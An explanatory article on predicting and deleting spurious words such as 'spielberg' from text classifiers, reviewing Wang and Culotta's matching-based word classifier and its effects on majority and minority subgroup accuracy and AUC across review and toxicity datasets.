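# Removing predicted spurious words from a text classifier: effects on majority and minority subgroup accuracy

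## Spurious words and the groups of texts they help or mislead

Text classification means sorting texts into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews or toxic and non-toxic comments. A program that does this, called a document classifier, is usually built by supervised learning. People label thousands of texts, and an algorithm looks for the settings that best reproduce their labels. Because the algorithm learns only from the texts and labels, it picks up any word that tends to occur with a label, whether or not a reader would consider the word a reason for that label.

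A spurious word correlates with a label in the training data without being a reason for it. The standard example is "Spielberg", which appears more often in positive film reviews than in negative ones because many of Steven Spielberg's films were well reviewed, even though naming a director isn't praise. A genuine word, such as "wonderful", is a reason for the label. Researchers have tried to predict which words are spurious and delete them, mostly in work from 2020 to 2023. Deleting these words leads a classifier to label some texts correctly that it had mislabeled, but also to mislabel others that it had right. The simplest kind of document classifier is enough to explain why.

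### A classifier that adds up words

That classifier is a bag-of-words logistic regression. "Bag of words" means that the model ignores word order and keeps only how often each word occurs. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, the model holds one coefficient for every feature, here every word in the vocabulary, and one constant, the bias. To score a text, it multiplies each word's count by that word's coefficient and adds everything up:

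score = bias + (coefficient of word 1 × count of word 1) + (coefficient of word 2 × count of word 2) + …

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), then turns the score into a probability that the text is positive. The text gets the positive label if this probability is above 0.5. A score of zero gives a probability of 0.5, so the label depends only on whether the score is above or below zero.

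Standard training sets the coefficients to minimize the average error on the training texts. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, illustrate the risk of this approach with four training reviews. The word "performances" appears in all three positive reviews but not in the negative one. A model that relies on that word classifies all four correctly but then labels "lackluster performances" as positive.

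Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a bag-of-words logistic regression to sentences from film reviews and looked at the words with large coefficients. The strongly positive words included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "spielberg" and "animated". The negative words included "failure" and "boring", but also "seagal", after Steven Seagal, an actor mostly known for martial-arts films. The coefficient of "seagal" was larger in magnitude than that of "failure", so looking for small coefficients is not a way to find the spurious words.

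Wang and Culotta call a word genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect it to help determine the label. Human annotators judged a few hundred words by this definition, and a second, small model (the word classifier) learned from their judgements to classify other words by comparing similar sentences. Researchers do not all agree on which words are spurious, since some words that look spurious do affect the label.

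In a toy model with a bias of zero, "spielberg" has a coefficient of +1.5, "tedious" −1.0 and "talky" −0.4. All other words in the two reviews below have coefficients of zero.

| Review | Score with "spielberg" | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Negative; contains "spielberg" and "tedious" | +0.5 (wrong) | −1.0 (right) |
| Positive; contains "spielberg" and "talky" | +1.1 (right) | −0.4 (wrong) |

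Deleting the director's name corrects the model's prediction for the first review but causes it to misclassify the second. The second reviewer liked a talky film, and the name was the model's only evidence of that.

More generally, if the rest of a review scores r, the total is r + 1.5 with "spielberg" in the text and r without it. Deleting the word changes the label only if r lies between −1.5 and 0, meaning the other words are mildly negative overall. Deletion corrects every negative review in that range and misclassifies every positive one. A positive review that also contains "masterpiece" is probably safe, because r is already above zero. How much harm deletion does therefore depends a good deal on how well the model uses the genuine words.

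### Majority and minority groups

Wang and Culotta split their test sentences into a minority and a majority group. The minority group contains sentences in which a spurious word should mislead the classifier, such as a negative sentence with "spielberg" or a positive one with "seagal". In the majority group, the spurious word points to the correct label. "Minority" here means that such texts are few, not that they concern social minorities, although the two can overlap when the spurious word names a social group.

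The definition follows a scheme from work on images. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) code both the label and the spurious attribute as +1 or −1. Examples belong to the majority if the two agree and to the minority if they disagree. The attribute and label correlate more strongly as the majority's share of the training data grows.

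The minority can be very small. In SST2, a widely used set of film-review texts, Chew and colleagues found that 92% of the training texts containing "spielberg" were positive, leaving a minority of 8%. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give a more extreme case from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers often used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" when writing contradictions, so these words came to signal contradiction. Only 1,521 of 206,175 training pairs contained one of these words and had a second sentence that followed from the first.

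Standard training minimises the average loss over examples, so the majority influences the result more than small minority groups do. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) attributes the poor performance on minorities to this imbalance.

An ordinary test would not reveal the problem either, because developers usually test on a random part of the labelled data, which has the same correlations as the rest. Of 100 held-out reviews that mention Spielberg, about 92 would again be positive, so a classifier that labelled them all positive because of the name would score about 92%. Wang and Culotta therefore did not expect deleting spurious words to raise accuracy on a random sample. They worried about what happens when the data change, for instance when Spielberg makes a bad film, and about toxicity classifiers that flag comments for mentioning an ethnic group.

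Chew and colleagues measured how misleading a test of this kind can be. They filtered Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative, then trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on them. The model scored 95.7% on test reviews filtered the same way, but only 53.3%, close to chance, on unfiltered reviews containing at least one of the two words. The same model trained on unfiltered data scored 95.6% on those unfiltered reviews, so they were not inherently hard. The perfect correlation in this experiment is harsher than the 92% that "spielberg" has in real reviews.

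### What the accuracy figures measure

Overall accuracy is the share of all test texts that the classifier labels correctly. If q is the minority's share of the test set, then

overall accuracy = (1 − q) × majority accuracy + q × minority accuracy.

Suppose that deleting the spurious words lowers majority accuracy by a loss L and raises minority accuracy by a gain G. Overall accuracy then changes by qG − (1 − q)L. Setting this to zero and solving for q gives the break-even share:

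q = L / (L + G).

Below that share deletion lowers overall accuracy, and above it deletion raises it. Say the majority falls from 95% to 80% and the minority rises from 45% to 70%. The loss is 15 points and the gain 25, so break-even is at 15/40 = 0.375. If the minority makes up a fifth of the test set, overall accuracy drops even though the minority gained more than the majority lost:

| Measure | Before deletion | After deletion |
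|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy | 95 | 80 |
| Minority accuracy | 45 | 70 |
| Overall accuracy (q = 0.2) | 85 | 78 |
| Average group accuracy | 70 | 75 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 45 | 70 |

Average group accuracy, in the fourth row, is the unweighted mean of the groups' accuracies, so a small group counts as much as a large one. With two groups, it equals the overall accuracy on a test set split evenly between them. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) uses a similar measure, the accuracy on a test set balanced so that attribute and label do not correlate. The name can be confusing because many papers use "average accuracy" for a mean weighted by group size. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), for example, weights each group by its share of the training data.

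Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier is least accurate. That is usually the minority, but the majority can become the worst group if deleting words lowers its accuracy enough. In the language-inference experiment, standard training reached 82.5% accuracy overall and 65.7% on the worst group.

The formula assumes that every test text belongs to one of the two groups. Texts without a spurious word add a third term. If their predicted labels stay the same after deletion, these texts make the change in overall accuracy smaller but don't affect its sign. In that case, q should be the minority's share of the texts that contain a spurious word.

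Two image experiments in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) can be used to check the arithmetic on real results. In the first, each input was a pair of handwritten digits, and the task was to name the left one, which the right one matched about 90% of the time. Training without the right digit lowered majority accuracy from 96.6% to 94.8% and raised minority accuracy from 53.4% to 64.1%. With those changes, overall accuracy would stay the same if the minority's share were 1.8/12.5, or about 14%. The actual share was about 10%, and overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 92.1%, as the arithmetic predicts.

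This result is odd because the left digit alone determines the answer, which makes the right digit redundant. But Khani and Liang trained the model on only 1,000 labelled examples, and the gap between the two versions shrank as they added more. Some of the majority's loss therefore occurs because the model has not yet learned the genuine features well.

The second experiment used photographs of celebrities. The task was to identify whether a person was wearing lipstick, and the spurious attribute was earrings, which makes four groups. Removing the earrings attribute lowered overall accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%, but raised the mean accuracy of the four groups from about 73% to 78%. Accuracy on the worst group, people with earrings but no lipstick, rose from 33.3% to 59.1%. This gain of almost 26 points had little effect on overall accuracy because the group was only 3.4% of the data.

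Some studies report AUC instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance level. It depends only on the ranking of the scores, not on the cut-off, so it can differ from accuracy. In the toy example, the positive review outranks the negative one both before deletion (+1.1 against +0.5) and after it (−0.4 against −1.0). AUC is therefore perfect in both cases, although accuracy is 50%.

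AUC also needs examples of both labels. Wang and Culotta used it for film and book reviews but used accuracy for toxicity, where each of their test groups contained a single label. The break-even formula is not exact for AUC, because the AUC of a pooled test set also compares positives from one group with negatives from the other.

### Ways of taking a word out

Removal deletes a word from the text or the vocabulary so that the classifier cannot use it. Masking replaces the word with a neutral placeholder that marks where it was. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*, tried both on hate speech detection with BERT, another pretrained language model. For removal, they deleted the spurious words from the training texts before fine-tuning, the further training that adapts such a model to a task. For masking, they replaced them all with one reserved token. They reasoned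 that when a word is simply deleted, the model may learn to rely on the words around it. With masking, the model can rely on the placeholder instead, which does no harm at test time because the placeholder never occurs in the test texts.

The absence from the test texts matters because replacing "spielberg" with a placeholder in both the training and test texts of a bag-of-words model would only rename the word. The placeholder would take over the coefficient of +1.5, and every score would stay the same.

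The effect of deleting a word also depends on when it is deleted. The toy example deletes "spielberg" only at test time, so "tedious" and "talky" keep their coefficients. In a bag-of-words model, this is the same as setting the coefficient for "spielberg" to zero. In a neural network, the effect is harder to interpret, because a text with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) argues for retraining after deletion, since accuracy may otherwise drop because the input is unfamiliar and not because information was lost. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) uses the accuracy of text classifiers after random deletions as a measure of how unfamiliar the inputs are, and compares using mask tokens with removing words.

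Deleting words before training avoids the mismatch, but the algorithm then refits all the other coefficients, and other words may carry the same information. If "spielberg" is deleted, for example, "steven" might provide much of the same information. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) had to modify the delete-and-retrain procedure for text because of this redundancy.

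Khani and Liang show the effect in a small linear model. One training example has a genuine feature and two spurious ones, all equal to 1, and the target is 2. Many sets of coefficients fit this perfectly, and the algorithm picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, which gives each feature a coefficient of 2/3. After retraining without one of the spurious features, the other two features get coefficients of 1, so the model relies more on the remaining spurious feature. Something similar happened with the celebrity photographs when hair colour served as a second spurious attribute. Removing hair colour while keeping earrings lowered accuracy on people with earrings but no lipstick from 37.0% to 33.3%. An incomplete list of spurious words could hurt the minority group in the same way.

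## Predicting which words are spurious from matched sentences

A deletion list can miss spurious words, in which case the model may rely on them more heavily, or it can include genuine words and remove real evidence. Correlation with the label doesn't separate the two kinds of word, since "seagal" and "failure" both correlate with bad reviews. A word is genuine if changing only that word would change the label. Statisticians call the effect of such a change a treatment effect. Nobody can observe it directly, because each reviewer wrote only one version of the review, so researchers have looked for pairs of texts that are nearly alike except for the word.

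### Paul's propensity scores

An early attempt, *Feature Selection as Causal Inference* (Paul, 2017), started from the odd finding that, in a collection of doctor reviews, "said" correlated more strongly with negative reviews than "horrible" did. Patients tended to use "said" when recounting trouble with receptionists or records, so the word appeared in complaints even though it isn't negative itself.

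A drug trial avoids this kind of confusion by assigning the treatment at random, which makes treated and untreated patients alike on average. Paul could not assign words to finished reviews, so he imitated a trial. Each document is a patient, containing the word is the treatment, and the label is the outcome. For every word, he trained a logistic regression to predict the probability that a document contains it from the rest of the document. This probability is the document's propensity score. He then paired each document containing the word with one that lacked it but had a similar score. A complaint about the front desk that contains "said" should be paired with a similar complaint that doesn't. If both are negative, the pair gives no evidence that "said" affects the label.

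To rank the words, Paul used McNemar's test, a significance test for paired data. The test normally counts only the pairs whose two labels differ. The formula that Paul gives is slightly different:

χ² = (TN − CP)² / (TN + CP),

where TN is the number of negative documents among those with the word, and CP the number of positive documents among their matches. Suppose that 80 of 100 reviews with "said" are negative, and so are 80 of their 100 matches. The word then makes no difference on average, yet the formula gives (80 − 20)² / 100 = 36, which is highly significant. If Paul's code followed the formula as printed, that may be part of the reason why "said" only dropped from fifth place to tenth.

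Paul compared his matching-based ranking with a ranking of the same words by an ordinary chi-squared test, which measures plain correlation. He used 20,000 doctor reviews, 50,000 film reviews and 100,000 product reviews. For each ranking, he trained sentiment classifiers on progressively longer lists of the top-ranked words, plotted their F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall), and measured the area under the curve. When he tested classifiers on the kind of review they had trained on, matching raised the area by 0.021 on average. Nearly all of this gain came from film reviews (0.809 against 0.742), and matching did slightly worse on product reviews. When he tested each classifier on the other two kinds of review, the average gain was 0.053. The largest gain came from training on film reviews and testing on product reviews (0.666 against 0.492).

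If matching had pushed spurious words down the list, we would expect a larger gain on unfamiliar reviews, because those words help on familiar data and mislead elsewhere. But Paul did not split his test reviews into majority and minority groups, so his averages don't show how accuracy changed in each group.

The method is also slow because it needs a separate regression for every word in the vocabulary. Paul dropped words found in fewer than 0.5% of documents for this reason, and suggested matching documents by the similarity of their contents instead.

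A more serious worry is that a propensity score crudely reduces a document with thousands of possible words to a single number. Shan, Foulds and Pan (2020), in *Causal Feature Selection with Dimension Reduction for Interpretable Text Classification*, tested this on 50 artificial datasets, where they knew which features affected the label. They measured how often a method ranked one such feature above a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so guessing would score 0.5. Propensity scores scored 0.55, matching on a compressed version of the data scored up to 0.68, and pairing each example with an artificial counterpart scored 0.78. The data were random numbers, not texts, but the experiment isolates the effect of match quality and shows that it is large.

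### Wang and Culotta's procedure

Wang and Culotta published their word classifier in November 2020. They match short stretches of text instead of whole documents, and they do not rely on the estimated treatment effect alone. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fit a document classifier, here a bag-of-words logistic regression.
2. Take the words with the largest coefficients, positive or negative, as candidates.
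3. For each sentence that contains a candidate, find the most similar context that lacks it.
4. Summarize each word's matches in a handful of numbers, its features.
5. Have people label some of the candidates as spurious or genuine, and fit a second logistic regression that predicts these labels from the features.
6. Apply this word classifier to the other candidates, which gives each a probability of being spurious.

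Sorting the words by that probability produces the deletion list.

The procedure was run on four datasets, each with equal numbers of the two labels. A candidate word needed a coefficient with an absolute value of at least about 1.0, or 0.7 for the tweets.

| Dataset | Texts | Candidate words | Matched sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 10,662 | 366 | 8,882 |
| Kindle book reviews | 20,232 | 270 | 24,882 |
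| Toxic comments | 15,216 | 329 | 8,414 |
| Toxic tweets | 6,774 | 341 | 9,224 |

The IMDB texts are single sentences with a positive or negative label. For the Kindle data, Wang and Culotta split Amazon reviews into sentences and kept those containing a sentiment keyword. Each sentence took its review's label, which was positive for four or five stars and negative for one or two. They checked 500 of these sentences by hand and found that 484 had the right label.

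The toxic comments come from Wikipedia discussion pages, and up to ten people rated each one. Wang and Culotta labelled a comment toxic if at least 70% of its raters considered it toxic, and non-toxic if at most 50% did. They again split the comments into sentences and kept those with a toxic keyword, so a harmless sentence from an abusive comment can carry the toxic label. The tweets were first selected by matching keywords from HateBase, a database of hate-speech terms, and human raters then labelled them as toxic or not. Most of the non-toxic tweets therefore use a suspicious word harmlessly, so the keywords distinguish toxic from non-toxic tweets less well than they would in a random sample of Twitter.

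### Finding a match

To match a sentence that contains "spielberg", Wang and Culotta delete the word and keep up to five words on either side of it. They use BERT to turn this context into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meaning and wording. They do the same for contexts around other words, in sentences that do not contain "spielberg", and pick the context whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the first. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

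The treatment effect of a word is the average difference in label between its N sentences and their matches:

treatment effect = (1/N) × Σ (label of sentence − label of its match).

Labels are +1 or −1, so each pair contributes 2, 0 or −2. Four of the pairs that Wang and Culotta found in the film reviews, with the contexts shortened, work out as follows:

| Context with the word | Closest match | Difference |
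|---|---|---|
| **refreshing** to see a movie (+1) | **rare** to see a movie (−1) | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| a lot of **fun** (+1) | a lot of **unfunny** (−1) | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| under the direction of **spielberg** (+1) | under the direction of **kevin** (+1) | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| slice of asian **cinema** (+1) | slice of **history** (+1) | 1 − 1 = 0 |

A word is probably a genuine positive word if most of its pairs give 2, and a genuine negative word if most give −2. If most pairs give 0, as they should for "spielberg", swapping the word usually doesn't change the label, so the word is probably spurious.

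The first pair also shows a weakness. "It's rare to see a movie that" isn't negative by itself. Something later in the sentence, outside the five-word window, presumably led to the negative label, but the formula attributes the whole difference to "refreshing". Such errors tend to cancel out over many pairs, but they can distort the estimate for a word with only a few pairs.

### Why the quality of the match helps

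The treatment effect equals the average label of the sentences with the word minus the average label of their matches. In SST2, 92% of the sentences with "spielberg" are positive, so their average label is 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84. If the matches are comparable sentences about film directors, and 92% of them are also positive, the treatment effect is zero. If the matches are so poor that they amount to random sentences, about half will be positive, because the datasets are balanced. Their average label will then be close to zero, and the treatment effect will be about 0.84.

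When the matches are bad, the estimate falls back to the raw correlation, which is strong for every candidate because candidates were selected that way. A large treatment effect is therefore informative only if the matches are close.

In the film reviews, Wang and Culotta found some genuine and spurious words with very similar treatment effects, but the genuine words had closer matches. One likely reason is that reviewers use words like "enjoyable" in stock phrases that they also use with the opposite adjective, whereas a name or a topic appears in unusual contexts of its own.

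The word classifier can use this pattern because it receives more than the treatment effect. Its features are:

- the treatment effect itself, a version that gives closer matches more weight, and a version restricted to the five closest matches;
- the average, the maximum and the standard deviation of the similarity scores, and the similarity of the five closest matches;
- the similarity of the closest positive and the closest negative sentence;
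- the word's coefficient in the document classifier;
- several measures of how the embeddings of a context and its match differ.

Before fitting the model, Wang and Culotta rescaled every feature to mean zero and standard deviation one, so the coefficients are comparable. On the film reviews, the coefficient was 1.3 for average match similarity and 0.8 for the treatment effect. With the other features held fixed, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity multiplies the odds that a word is genuine by e^1.3, or about 3.7, and the same increase in the treatment effect multiplies them by about 2.2. I would not read much into the exact ratio of the two coefficients, because several features measure nearly the same thing and the model can divide the weight among them in different ways.

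Match quality alone predicts reasonably well whether a word is genuine. In a follow-up, *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (December 2020), Wang and Culotta looked for each word's closest match with the opposite label and called the word genuine if the similarity exceeded 0.95. For instance, "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film" have identical contexts and score 1.00. Humans judged 27 of the 32 words above the threshold to be genuine in the film reviews (84%), and 19 of 23 in the Kindle reviews (83%).

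However, the rule found only a quarter of the 76 genuine words that annotators had identified among the Kindle candidates. A close match is good evidence that a word is genuine, but choosing words to delete requires evidence that they are spurious, and the lack of a close match is only weak evidence of that.

A genuine sentiment word that usually appears alongside other praise can have a small treatment effect and therefore look spurious, however good the matches are. *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li et al., 2025) points to sentences like "This movie is excellent and marvelous", which is still positive when "excellent" is replaced with a neutral word, so "excellent" appears to have no effect. On the Kindle reviews, positive words had an average treatment effect of 0.547 when the rest of the sentence had as many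 negative as positive words, but 0.239 when it had three more positive words than negative ones. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (Cheng, Zhou et al., 2025) repeats the criticism, but uses the flagged words to guide the training of the document classifier instead of just deleting them.

### How well the word classifier does

Two annotators labelled the words and agreed on 96% of them. Most disagreements concerned slang and abbreviations. If each had labelled a random third of the words spurious, they would have agreed on about 55%, so 96% is high. Two people can therefore apply the definition consistently, but their shared judgement may still be wrong, particularly for words whose meaning depends on the sentence.

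Wang and Culotta tested the word classifier within and across domains. Within a domain, they used ten-fold cross-validation, splitting the labelled words into ten parts and scoring each part with a model fitted on the other nine. Across domains, they fitted the model on one dataset and applied it to the other dataset for the same task, pairing film reviews with book reviews and comments with tweets.

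| Dataset | Spurious words | Genuine words | AUC within domain | AUC across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 90 | 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle book reviews | 119 | 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Toxic comments | 40 | 73 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Toxic tweets | 72 | 45 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

All eight figures are above chance. The words tested were those a document classifier had already selected for their strong correlations. Some of the spurious positive words appeared in 20 positive texts and only a few negative ones.

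People had already labelled 264 of the 366 film candidates and 219 of the 270 book candidates, so the word classifier saved little work on those datasets. It saves much more when labels from one dataset can also be used for another. This transfer is possible because the features describe a word's matches rather than the word itself.

Wang and Culotta write that transfer barely lowers the score except on toxic tweets, where it is 6% worse, and they attribute this to the poor quality of the tweets' text. But in their table, the AUC on tweets rises from 0.686 to 0.744, and the large drop is on toxic comments, from 0.823 to 0.726. Perhaps the two tweet figures are in the wrong rows, which would explain the 6%. The drop of almost ten points on comments would remain, and Wang and Culotta don't mention it.

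The smaller differences may be noise. With this many labelled words, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.05 by the usual approximation. The apparent gains from transfer on books and tweets are about that size, so they are weak evidence that labels from another domain work better than a dataset's own.

### Errors and the deletion list

According to Wang and Culotta, many mistakes involve genuine words that are too rare to have good matches. These words have low similarity scores, so they resemble spurious words. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the Kindle data have the lowest within-domain AUC even though they have about 92 matched sentences per candidate, compared with 24 to 27 in the other three datasets.

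For film reviews, the five words with the highest predicted probability of being spurious were "unintentional", "russian", "benigni" (after the actor and director Roberto Benigni), "animated" and "pulls". The model fitted on book reviews instead ranked "visceral", "mike", "unintentional", "strange" and "intelligent" highest. "Mike" is clearly spurious, but a reviewer who calls a film "intelligent" is usually praising it. For toxic comments, the model ranked "parasites" among the words most likely to be spurious, although the annotators considered it genuinely toxic.

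At an AUC of 0.657, the model ranks a randomly chosen genuine word as more likely to be spurious than a randomly chosen spurious word about a third of the time. At 0.823, this happens about 18% of the time. AUC alone doesn't determine how many genuine words would end up on a deletion list, since that also depends on the length of the list and how many candidates are spurious.

The reported AUC can be converted into a rough estimate of the share of deleted words that are truly spurious. The estimate assumes that the model's scores for spurious and genuine words follow two bell curves of equal width, just far enough apart to produce that AUC, and that as many words are deleted as there are labelled spurious ones. The table compares this expected share with the share on a random list. The last column gives the shares that Cheng and colleagues measured when they built a similar word classifier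 with the same datasets and human labels, and flagged the same number of words.

| Dataset | Words deleted | Spurious share, random list | Spurious share, calculated from AUC | Spurious share, measured by Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 90 | 34% | 60% | 32% |
| Kindle book reviews | 119 | 54% | 65% | 37% |
| Toxic comments | 40 | 35% | 66% | 55% |
| Toxic tweets | 72 | 62% | 72% | 74% |

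The measured shares are roughly in line with the calculated ones for the toxicity data but far lower for the reviews. On book reviews, the list was worse than a random draw from the labelled words, which is hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.657. Cheng and colleagues built this model as a baseline for their own measure and considered only words that occur in more than ten sentences, so their version may differ from the original in important ways. Their own measure did better on all four datasets, but only 41% of the words it flagged on book reviews were spurious.

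Even under the more favourable calculation, 36 of the 90 words deleted from the film reviews are genuine, about a fifth of all the words the annotators labelled genuine. The classifier could have used these words to recognise a positive review after "spielberg" was deleted. A shorter list would be more accurate, with about 23 spurious words in the top 30 under the same assumptions, but it would leave the other 67 spurious words in the vocabulary.

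## Deleting the predicted words from four sentiment and toxicity classifiers

In the second half of their 2020 paper, Wang and Culotta used these imperfect rankings to delete words from each document classifier's vocabulary, starting with the word most likely to be spurious. They tracked the scores of the majority and minority groups as they deleted more words.

### Test groups and deletion orders

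Wang and Culotta built the two groups by taking the same number of sentences for every top word, so a rare name like "benigni" counts as much as a word found in hundreds of reviews. This makes the comparison between deletion orders fairer, because no order can look better early on just by starting with a frequent word. But it also means that the two groups together are not a random sample of reviews. A random sample would include many sentences with no spurious word, and a few frequent words would account for most of the effect.

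They compared four orders of deletion:

- Human-labelled: only words that the annotators had called spurious, in random order.
- Random: all the top words, spurious and genuine alike, in random order.
- Same-domain prediction: words ranked by a word classifier fitted on the same dataset, with cross-validation so that no word's own label influenced its rank.
- Cross-domain prediction: words ranked by a word classifier fitted on the other dataset for the same task.

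The human-labelled order represents a word classifier that makes no mistakes, and the random order represents having no word classifier.

The annotators' labels presumably also determined each sentence's group. If the annotators overlooked a spurious word, the test omits the sentences in which that word misleads the classifier. Their judgements could also shift. They labelled "definitely" as genuine for book reviews, but *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality* (Wang, Shu and Culotta, 2021) lists it as an example of a spurious word in sentiment classification.

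Wang and Culotta added two baselines that do not delete words one by one. In one, they kept only the words in a sentiment lexicon of 2,724 positive and 5,078 negative words, merged from two published lists. A classifier fitted on these words scored 0.776 on film reviews, 0.636 on book reviews, 0.592 on toxic comments and 0.881 on toxic tweets. Wang and Culotta report that these scores are 0.05 to 0.2 lower than those of their deletion methods, but they do not say which test group the scores refer to.

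They give three reasons for the gap. The lexicon lacks words that matter in only one domain, such as "typo" in book reviews. A word like "joke" can be praise in one sentence and an insult in another, although this is a problem for any bag-of-words model, with or without a lexicon. Finally, sentiment differs from toxicity, so a word like "unhappy" can be negative without being toxic.

The other baseline, which Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues had suggested, changes the training data but not the vocabulary. Wang and Culotta identified the majority and minority sentences in the training set, cut the majority down to the size of the minority, and fitted the classifier again. If 92 of 100 sentences with "spielberg" are positive, this leaves eight positive and eight negative ones. The name no longer predicts the label, so its coefficient should shrink towards zero. But this discards the other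 84 sentences, along with whatever the model could have learned from the genuine words in them. Downsampling also requires knowing the spurious words in advance, and the word classifier is meant to identify them. Wang and Culotta plot this baseline's score as a horizontal line but give no number for it.

### What happened to each group

The results come mainly as curves, with rounded figures for the largest changes:

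| Dataset | Measure | Majority group | Minority group | Both groups combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | AUC | falls about 20 points | rises by up to 20 points | gradually falls |
| Kindle book reviews | AUC | falls about 20 points | rises by up to 30 points | gradually falls |
| Toxic comments | accuracy | no figure stated | rises by up to 20 points | no figure stated |
| Toxic tweets | accuracy | no figure stated | rises by up to 30 points | no figure stated |

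"Up to" refers to the best point on a curve. A developer would need correctly labelled minority texts to tell when deletion had reached that point. A developer who had to choose the number of deletions beforehand would probably gain less.

A loss of 20 points in the majority group is large, but a single sentence may offer little evidence besides the spurious word.

On book reviews, the minority gained more AUC than the majority lost. This is expected if spurious words widen the gap between positive and negative scores in the majority and narrow it by the same amount in the minority, because the same change in the gap moves AUC less near its ceiling. For example, if deleting the words takes the majority from an AUC of 0.95 to 0.75, and the scores follow bell curves, the minority must have started at about 0.38 and would rise 37 points to 0.75. On film reviews, the best minority gain was only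 about as large as the majority's loss, perhaps because some of the deleted words were genuine, and losing those hurts both groups.

### Why the curves level off

According to Wang and Culotta, the minority score rises as spurious words are deleted, then levels off. The sampling explains much of this, since every top word has the same number of test sentences and each correct deletion should therefore help a similar number of them. Once a sentence has lost its misleading words, deleting more spurious words can't help it. The remaining errors have other causes, such as genuine words too rare to have a large coefficient.

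Accuracy rises at different speeds under the different orders because they delete different numbers of genuine words. In the first 90 deletions from the labelled film words, the human-labelled order removes 90 spurious words. By a rough calculation from the word classifier's AUC, the same-domain order removes about 54 and a random order about 31. This fits with Wang and Culotta's remark that their predictions clearly beat the random order on film reviews.

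They call the procedure feature selection, which normally means refitting the classifier on the remaining vocabulary, but they do not say whether they refit it. If they did, other words could have replaced part of a deleted word's effect, and the minority subgroup's score would level off lower than if the other coefficients had stayed fixed.

On book reviews, deleting words ranked by the film-review word classifier worked better than deleting words ranked by the book-review one. The film-review classifier was also slightly better at recognising spurious book words (an AUC of 0.699 against 0.657). The difference may be noise, but it could also reflect the amount of training data, since the film data supplied 264 labelled words and cross-validation on the book data left only about 197 for each fit. The film-review classifier's top five words were "finds", "mother", "girl", "us" and "humans",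 and the annotators agreed that all five were spurious. The book-review classifier's top five were "boy", "issues", "benefits", "teaches" and "girl", of which the annotators considered "benefits" genuine.

### Combining the two groups' AUCs

Wang and Culotta attribute the fall in the combined score to the majority group having more sentences than the minority group. That explanation would follow directly from the break-even formula if the score were accuracy, but AUC also depends on pairs of sentences from different groups.

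A positive majority sentence and a negative minority sentence both contain a word like "spielberg". If such words have similar coefficients, deleting them lowers both scores by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking also stays the same for a positive minority sentence and a negative majority sentence, which both contain a word like "seagal". In this idealised case, only pairs from the same group can change order.

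Say the minority makes up a share q of the combined set, and each group is half positive. Pairs within the minority are then q² of all pairs, and pairs within the majority are (1 − q)². With a minority gain G and a majority loss L, the combined AUC changes by

q²G − (1 − q)²L.

With the book-review figures (G = 30, L = 20), the combined AUC falls whenever q is below about 45%, whereas the break-even point under the accuracy formula is 40%. With the film-review figures (both 20), the break-even point is 50% under both formulas. Wang and Culotta's explanation therefore still applies, but squaring the shares gives a small minority even less weight. If q were a third, the combined AUC for book reviews would fall by 5.6 points, while the accuracy formula gives a fall of 3.3 points.

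Neither figure says what would happen to ordinary reviews, because the combined set contains only sentences chosen for their spurious words.

### Test sets with only one label

The toxicity results are harder to interpret. Wang and Culotta looked only for words that signal toxicity, so every majority sentence is toxic and every minority sentence is non-toxic.

This makes the minority gain easy to achieve. If the other coefficients stay fixed, deleting a word with a positive coefficient lowers the toxicity score of every text that contains it, so a non-toxic text can only move towards the correct label. Deleting even a toxic word like "idiot" helps with a harmless sentence such as "please don't call him an idiot". A classifier that labelled everything non-toxic would score 100% on the minority group and 0% on the majority group.

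The lexicon baseline scored 0.881 on tweets, its highest score on any dataset, even though a list of sentiment words should be a poor guide to toxicity. If that figure is for the minority group, a classifier could reach it by rarely labeling a tweet toxic.

The random order controls for some of this. It draws from the same candidates, which all signal toxicity, so deleting its words also pushes predictions towards "non-toxic". If the predicted order does better after equally many deletions, the difference must come from the choice of words. But the minority sentences were chosen because they contain spurious words, so deleting a list rich in spurious words changes more of them than deleting a random list does. The predicted order could therefore do better simply because it shifts more of the test sentences towards "non-toxic". Wang and Culotta also report a clear advantage over the random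 order only for film reviews. For toxicity, they say that the methods behave differently, and they point to the smaller number of spurious words and the poor quality of the tweets.

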